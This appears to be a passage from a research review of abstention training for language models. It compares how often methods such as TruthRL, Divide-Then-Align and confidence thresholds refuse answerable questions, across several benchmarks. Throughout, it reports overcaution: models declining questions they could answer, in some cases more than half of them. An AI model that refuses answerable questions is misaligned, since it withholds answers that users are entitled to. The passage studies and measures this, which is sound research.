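The published percentages for Known Unknowns fit a test of 23 unanswerable and 23 answerable questions, so u is one half and the last factor is 1. For TIAR on Qwen3, the rate is 1.00 × (1 / 0.657 − 1), or 52%, which is 12 of the 23 answerable questions. On Llama it is 4%, or one question. TruthRL's rates are 35% on Qwen3 and 9% on Llama, but with so few questions, the differences from TIAR are only four refusals and one refusal.

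The same precision and recall would imply very different rates of refusing answerable questions in a test with a different share of unanswerable questions. According to Wen and colleagues, that share is 20% in one conversational dataset, 31% in SelfAware and 50% or more in several others.

| Unanswerable share of the test | Llama, recall 100%, precision 95.8% | Qwen3, recall 100%, precision 65.7% |
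|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 13% |
| 31% | 2% | 23% |
| 50% (actual) | 4% | 52% |
| 65% | 8% | 97% |

High precision is weak evidence that a model rarely refuses answerable questions. If 80% of a test's questions were unanswerable, a model with 95% precision and 70% recall would still refuse about 15% of the answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that such refusals are rare because precision is close to 1 on most of their datasets.

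Even a correctly calculated rate may not measure how often a model withholds an answer it could have given. AbstentionBench counts a response as an abstention if it expresses enough doubt or adds caveats, even when it also answers the question. With TIAR, Qwen3 was marked correct on all 23 answerable questions in Known Unknowns, so all 12 of its false abstentions must have included the right answer. Some of the 12 may also be grading errors, since the automatic grader agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

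In *MARO*'s (2026) tests on Korean policy reports, one configuration refused all ten unanswerable questions but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. Another never refused an unanswerable question outright, but usually acknowledged that the answer was missing and then offered related information. How well the second configuration abstains depends on whether such responses count as abstentions.

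### Answers from memory and from retrieved passages

Some systems search a document collection and add the passages they find to the prompt. A question is then answerable if the answer is in either the passages or the model's memory. Developers often fine-tune models to cope with irrelevant passages, but these models tend to answer everything. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, used DPO to teach three such models to abstain when neither source has the answer.

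The researchers sorted questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions into four groups, based on whether the model could answer from memory and whether the passages it was given supported the correct answer. For the training data, they tested memory by sampling the model's answers without passages, and had GPT-4o judge the passages. The preferred response was the correct answer if memory or the passages sufficed, and "I don't know" if neither did. In the latter case, the rejected responses included the correct answer, because the model could only have guessed it.

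The first three columns of figures below show the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the last shows abstentions. Sun and colleagues do not report the "both" group separately, so its figures are estimates from the overall results and the group sizes, and may be off by a few points.

| Model and version | Both sources | Memory only | Passages only | Neither: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
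| Llama 2 7B, starting model | about 91 | 76 | 62 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B, without DPO | about 61 | 52 | 29 | 79 |
| Llama 2 7B, Divide-Then-Align | about 92 | 69 | 53 | 65 |
| Llama 2 13B, starting model | about 95 | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, Divide-Then-Align | about 92 | 77 | 46 | 57 |
| Llama 3 8B, starting model | about 86 | 55 | 47 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B, Divide-Then-Align | about 90 | 63 | 49 | 68 |

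The version without DPO kept the supervised loss and a small added task of predicting the question's group. It lost correct answers even where both sources agreed. With DPO, the 7B model lost correct answers only on questions that just one source could answer, and Llama 3 gave more correct answers than before in every group.

About 34% of the test questions for the 7B model were answerable from neither source, so the conversion formula gives its false-abstention rates.

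| Llama 2 7B version | Correct on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| Supervised | 37 | 81 | 56% |
| Supervised, with examples in the prompt | 63 | 53 | 16% |
| Divide-Then-Align | 64 | 65 | 21% |
| DPO, labels from passages only | 49 | 77 | 33% |
| DPO, labels from memory only | 33 | 71 | 38% |

A model trained with Divide-Then-Align refused far fewer answerable questions than one trained with plain supervision. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar drop with DPO. The Divide-Then-Align model also abstained less on unanswerable questions, so part of its drop came from a greater willingness to answer in general. The supervised model's excess caution was easy to reverse without further training, since adding three examples to its prompt, two answered and one refused, brought its false-abstention rate below that of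 the Divide-Then-Align model.

The last two rows show the effect of incomplete labels. If researchers check only the passages, they teach the model to refuse questions it could answer from memory, and if they check only memory, the model learns to refuse questions it could answer from the passages. By the same calculation, Divide-Then-Align's false-abstention rate is about 12% on the 13B model and about 17% on Llama 3.

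The share of training examples that favored "I don't know" also had a large effect. At 50%, the 7B model abstained on 43% of unanswerable questions and about 6% of answerable ones. At 70%, the share in the main experiment, the rates were 65% and 21%. At 90%, the rate for unanswerable questions hardly changed, but the rate for answerable ones rose to about 37%.

These refusal rates also include questions the model would have got wrong. After Divide-Then-Align training, the 7B model refused 21% of the answerable questions, but the share it answered correctly fell by only 6.5 points. Before this training, the model had missed 38% of the questions answerable only from the passages, so many of the refusals probably replaced wrong answers.

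### Comparison with closed-book tests

Losses appear to be smaller on math. Abstain-R1 refused only 0.4% of answerable math problems. Even if the base model had solved all the refused problems, they would make up less than 1% of the problems it solved. Yang and colleagues' four training methods had false-abstention rates of 10% to 16% on TriviaQA. Both results were measured on the kind of question used in training, and the different definitions of "answerable" can't account for the gap between them.

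Abstain-R1's reward penalized every refusal of a complete problem, even those the model couldn't solve, so the model learned to attempt them. It still got 28% of the answerable math problems wrong. Closed-book training instead teaches a model to refuse questions it would get wrong, which is harder because the question itself doesn't show what the model knows.

Outside math, the rates are not clearly lower. Divide-Then-Align's rates of 12% to 21% are similar to many closed-book results, and Abstain-R1 refused 39% of answerable world-knowledge questions. That figure and the 0.4% come from the same model, but its reinforcement learning used only math problems, so the gap could come from the kind of question or from the training data.

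*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) also found a very low false-refusal rate on familiar material. It tested four versions of a model on 281 sound claims, and the share they wrongly refused ranged from 1.1% to 91.1%. The version with the lowest rate also refused every flawed claim in a separate test and named the specific flaw. But 276 of the 281 sound claims were of the same kind as its training data, and the other five are too few to show whether the low rate would hold for other kinds of claims.

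## Training methods compared at the same answer rate

A model that refuses more questions usually makes fewer errors and more false abstentions, even if it is no better at judging what it knows. This makes false-abstention rates hard to compare between models that answer different shares of a test. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared training methods at the same answer rate.

They explain the problem with two invented models. A cautious one answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while a bold one answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all the questions, the cautious model answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, and the bold one answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. Neither the number of wrong answers nor the number of correct ones shows which model is better at choosing which questions to answer, since the bold model might also be right 99% of the time if it answered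 only the 5% it was surest of.

### Confidence thresholds as a baseline

A developer can get abstentions without training a model to abstain. The base model answers every question, a separate estimator gives each answer a confidence score, and the system shows "I don't know" in place of answers that score below a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the answer rate without retraining. Zhang and colleagues counted how many questions each abstention-trained model answered, set the threshold so that the system showed the same number of the base model's answers, and compared the two risks.

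The comparison included four estimates of confidence. The simplest is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when prompted to say whether its answer is true. For semantic entropy, ten more answers are sampled from the model and a program groups them by meaning. Confidence is low if the answers are spread over many groups. A probe is a small classifier, trained on graded answers, that predicts from the model's internal state whether the answer is right.

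The researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets, Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. For each of the nine combinations, they applied R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO to the same starting model, using the same training questions. They also trained a version for accuracy alone, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and applied thresholds to its answers. The table gives the average risk over the nine combinations, with TruthRL's reward for abstaining set to 0.

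| | R-Tuning | TruthRL | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer rate | 42.7 | 55.8 | 41.4 |
| Risk of the abstention-trained model | 29.0 | 26.9 | 32.0 |
| Base model, semantic-entropy threshold | 23.6 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| Base model, probe threshold | 24.8 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| Accuracy-trained model, semantic-entropy threshold | 22.8 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Accuracy-trained model, probe threshold | 20.9 | 26.0 | 22.6 |

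When answer rates aren't matched, R-Tuning and TruthRL look similar, with risks of 29.0% and 26.9%. But R-Tuning answered fewer questions, which should have made a low risk easier to reach. The semantic-entropy threshold had a lower risk than R-Tuning in all nine combinations and a higher risk than TruthRL in eight.

R-Tuning's poor result applies to its main version, with "I am unsure" counted as an abstention. That version's training targets include reference answers that the base model didn't know, which may encourage the model to state facts it doesn't know. The researchers did not test R-Tuning-R, which replaces those answers with a refusal. UCPO's result depends heavily on one model, Qwen3, which accounts for about two thirds of UCPO's average gap from the threshold.

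### Better answers and better choices

A model can lower its risk at a fixed answer rate by producing fewer wrong answers in the first place, or by withholding more of the wrong ones and fewer of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues separate these effects by comparing the base and trained models' responses to each question.

The count starts with the questions the base model got wrong. Some become right after training and some become abstentions, which removes errors, while some of the base model's right answers become wrong, which adds errors. Dividing the errors that remain by the number of answers gives:

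risk = base error rate / answer rate − answering gain − abstention precision × (1 − answer rate) / answer rate

The answering gain is the number of newly right answers minus the number of newly wrong ones, divided by the number of questions answered. A threshold has an answering gain of zero because it doesn't change the answers.

For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, at an answer rate of 72.7%, the formula gives a risk of 54.7 − 6.1 − 32.4 = 16.2% for TruthRL and 54.7 − 0 − 32.6 = 22.1% for the semantic-entropy threshold. TruthRL's lower risk here comes entirely from better answers.

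TruthRL's average abstention precision was 84.3%, so about 16% of its abstentions were on questions the base model had answered correctly. The average was similar for the semantic-entropy threshold, at 84.6%, but lower for P(True), at 74.8%, and log-probability, at 59.5%. Compared with the semantic-entropy threshold, TruthRL's better answers lowered its risk by 5.0 points, while its slightly worse choice of which questions to answer raised it by 0.7 points.

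This comparison may put TruthRL at a slight disadvantage. Abstention precision depends on which questions the base model got right. The threshold is applied to that model's own answers, but TruthRL's training may have changed some of them. Even so, there is no sign in the figures that learning to abstain made the model much better at choosing which questions to refuse.

### False-abstention rates at the same answer rate

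These figures also determine the false-abstention rate, through the formula introduced earlier:

false-abstention rate = (1 − answer rate) × (1 − abstention precision) / base accuracy

For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the risk formula implies a base accuracy of 60.2%. TruthRL abstained on 27.3% of questions with a precision of 86.23%, so its false-abstention rate, the share of questions it refused among those the base model could answer, was 0.273 × 0.138 / 0.602, or 6.2%. The semantic-entropy threshold had a precision of 86.83% and a false-abstention rate of 6.0%. The table shows the same calculation for all nine combinations.

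| Model and test | Base accuracy | Answer rate | TruthRL's abstention precision | False-abstention rate, TruthRL | False-abstention rate, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Natural Questions | 33 | 51 | 87 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5, PopQA | 20 | 20 | 92 | 33.9 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 60 | 73 | 86 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3, Natural Questions | 37 | 50 | 85 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3, PopQA | 22 | 20 | 89 | 39.5 | 35.8 |
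| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 67 | 78 | 84 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 51 | 77 | 78 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama, PopQA | 35 | 43 | 87 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 81 | 90 | 71 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

On average, TruthRL refused 17.6% of the questions the base model had right, and the threshold withheld answers to 17.0%. The rates vary much more between tests than between the two methods, and they are highest where abstention precision is highest. On PopQA, Qwen2.5 refused a third of the questions it used to get right. Its precision was still 92%, because it refused 80% of the test and the base model had answered few of the questions correctly.

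Qwen2.5's accuracy on TriviaQA does not reveal its false abstentions, since it rose slightly after TruthRL training, from 60.2% to 60.9%.

When a threshold uses a poor confidence estimate, the model refuses many more questions it could have answered. At the same answer rate on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5's false-abstention rate would be 11% with P(True) and 26% with log-probability. Refusing questions at random would give 27%.

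Grading errors make all these rates uncertain. Zhang and colleagues had people check three samples of 100 outputs. In each sample, the grading model had marked eight or nine correct answers wrong, and across all 300 outputs it had accepted only one wrong answer. If 8% of Qwen2.5's original TriviaQA outputs were right but marked wrong, TruthRL's actual false-abstention rate could be from about 6% to 12%. It would be 6% if the model refused those questions as rarely as others it had answered correctly, and 12% if it refused them as often as those it had answered incorrectly. The same errors affect the threshold, so they matter less for the comparison.

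The researchers also excluded questions on which any method produced an invalid output, such as endless repetition. Most of these failures came from the base models, so counting them as errors would have made the thresholds look worse. TruthRL's prompt included the option to say "I don't know" when uncertain, while the base model's did not, so TruthRL's rates include the prompt's effect. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

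### Training for accuracy first

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, applying a threshold to a model trained for accuracy should work as well as TruthRL. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points. With a threshold, it also lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average.

With a probe, the accuracy-trained model had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three rewards for abstaining. Its risk was 1.5 points lower on average, but that advantage came entirely from Qwen3, where the difference was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower on average, so it made almost no difference whether training included abstention or left it to a threshold.

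Accuracy training can damage the signals that a threshold relies on. When Llama used a semantic-entropy threshold to decide which TriviaQA questions to answer, accuracy training raised its risk from 7.1% to 9.7% at R-Tuning's answer rate. When a probe supplied the signal instead, accuracy training lowered the risk from 8.2% to 6.0%, probably because the researchers fitted a new probe to the retrained model.

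The accuracy-trained model also withholds some right answers. When a probe's threshold was set to match TruthRL's answer rate, Qwen2.5 showed right answers to 59.9% of TriviaQA questions. Given the range of improvements, its accuracy without a threshold was between 62.6% and 66.1%, so the threshold withheld about 4% to 9% of its right answers. Unlike with TruthRL's refusals, the model had already produced these answers, so a developer could release them by lowering the threshold.

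### The reward for abstaining as a control

TruthRL's reward for abstaining should affect its answer rate in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues trained separate Qwen2.5 models with rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0. At −1 the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 the answer rate dropped abruptly on all three tests, and higher rewards changed it little and in no consistent direction. In theory, the answer rate should fall steadily, because raising the reward from −1 to 0 moves the break-even point from 0% to 50%.

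Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 had little further effect. Qwen2.5 answered 73.9% of TriviaQA questions at a reward of −0.5 and 72.7% at both 0 and 0.5. On PopQA, Llama's answer rate rose from 38% to 43% to 46% at the same three rewards, even though abstaining earned more each time. In the other eight combinations, the answer rate varied by less than five points.

The drop at −0.9 is much larger than that reward justifies. If the abstentions there were about as precise as at a reward of 0, the base model would have answered about 14% of the refused TriviaQA questions correctly. Answering them would have earned about −0.72 on average, better than the −0.9 for abstaining.

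GRPO's normalization may explain the jump. Che and colleagues showed that it can cancel the size of the penalty when answers are rare. A similar effect can occur on hard questions even when answers are common. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, each scored −1, and one abstention. After normalization, the abstention has an advantage of 2 whether it scored −0.9 or 0, because only the order of the two scores matters. If the abstention also scored −1, its advantage would be zero.

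Suppose the model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If abstaining earns a reward of −0.9, the break-even point is 5%, so answering has the higher expected reward. But about two thirds of groups with four attempts and one abstention will contain no right answer, and the push towards abstaining in those groups outweighs the push towards answering in the others. The model therefore learns to refuse. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would learn to answer.

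Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits that division, and their models did abstain more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. On MATH, the abstention rate was 0.1%, 6%, 8%, 13% and 34% at penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. This fits the explanation, although the task also differed. Wei and colleagues' test of TruthRL fits it less well, since their answer rate changed by 18 points with ordinary GRPO, which includes the division.

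### Other comparisons with thresholds

Mohamadi and colleagues found that trained abstention performed better than a confidence threshold on MATH. Their baseline, RLCR, rewards a model for right answers and for stating its confidence accurately. At a penalty of 5, the abstention-trained model answered 87.0% of the problems with a risk of 6.0%. The RLCR model, with its threshold at the break-even point of 83%, answered 86.7% with a risk of 6.7%.

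At a penalty of 10, the abstention-trained model answered 66% of the problems with a risk of 4.2%, while the RLCR model answered 45% with a risk of 5.7%. The answer rates no longer match, but extra caution can't explain the abstention-trained model's lower risk, because it answered more problems. The threshold reduced the RLCR model's correct answers from 88.7% to 42.7% of all problems, a false-abstention rate of 52%. The abstention-trained model's rate is at most 39%, measured against the model trained without a penalty.

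RLCR's stated confidence gave only coarse control over how often the model abstained. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, while raising it to 91% quadrupled the abstentions. Semantic entropy or a probe might have allowed finer control. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) compared RLCR with another way of training stated confidence, using a 30-billion-parameter model. The two methods had similar risks at equal answer rates, but the other method could reach lower answer rates than RLCR.

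A better estimate of whether each answer is right can recover correct answers that would otherwise be withheld, without changing the model that produces them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deciding which of Qwen3 14B's answers to TriviaQA questions to show. One was a P(True) threshold, and the other was a selector made by fine-tuning the same model on 8,000 graded answers to predict which were right.

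The selector answered 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the P(True) threshold, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. It therefore answered 26.4% of all questions correctly, compared with 15.6%, and the threshold had withheld those additional right answers. On Natural Questions, however, the selector scored worse than a system that always abstains. Terven and colleagues also trained four reinforcement-learning variants that could abstain and found no consistent gains from the changes they tested. Those runs used 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector, so they are weak evidence against training a model to abstain.

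Models prompted to abstain when unsure can be extremely cautious. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and PopQA. The prompt stated a minimum chance of being right and allowed only an answer or "I abstain". When the minimum was 50%, the models answered only 7% of the questions. With a 50% threshold on P(True) scores instead, adjusted to match actual success rates, they answered 46%.

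The averages imply that models given the prompt withheld almost nine in ten of the answers they got right when told never to abstain, while with the threshold they withheld about three in ten. But Moon found no clear difference in accuracy between P(True) and the prompt at equal answer rates. The prompt's high false-abstention rate therefore seems to come from how many questions the models refused, rather than from a worse choice of which to refuse.

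### Costs of each approach

Setting a threshold also requires suitable data. Moon adjusted P(True) on TriviaQA, applied it to PopQA, and kept only answers estimated to be more than 75% likely to be right. The models answered 29% of the questions, but fewer than three quarters of those answers were right. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem because they set each threshold on the test questions to give a chosen number of answers, and trained the probes on questions from the same source.

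A model trained to follow a stated minimum confidence can fail to do so when the prompt differs from those used in training. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on prompts that gave the minimum as 50% or 90%, then tested it at 75%. The trained model refused about 95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with an estimated confidence above 75%. Adding an instruction to keep the reply to a few words raised the answer rate from 1% to more than 93%. The same training gave a better result at 75% on Qwen2.5 7B.

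The main practical reason to train a model to abstain is that it can then answer or refuse in one pass, with no separate estimator. Semantic entropy requires eleven responses per question instead of one, which takes a lot of compute for a model that reasons at length. A probe takes little compute to run, but developers need graded answers and access to the model's internal state, and they may have to refit the probe whenever the model changes.

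Mohamadi and colleagues add that a threshold can only be applied to a finished answer, whereas a model working on a hard problem may have to decide earlier whether to keep going. They also use abstentions to pass problems between models. Their most cautious MATH model tries each problem first, and whenever a model abstains, a less cautious one takes over. The five models together solved 90.0% of the problems with 1.6 attempts on average, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 attempts by the model trained without a penalty. In such a system, a false abstention often leads to extra computation rather than a missing answer.

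Developers can also add a probe to a model trained to abstain. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3 trained using TruthRL. The probe could withhold more answers but could not recover the ones the model had refused to give. On TriviaQA, the combination did about as well as the accuracy-trained model with a probe. On Natural Questions and PopQA, it sometimes had a lower risk at low answer rates, so abstention training may still help users who want only the safest answers.
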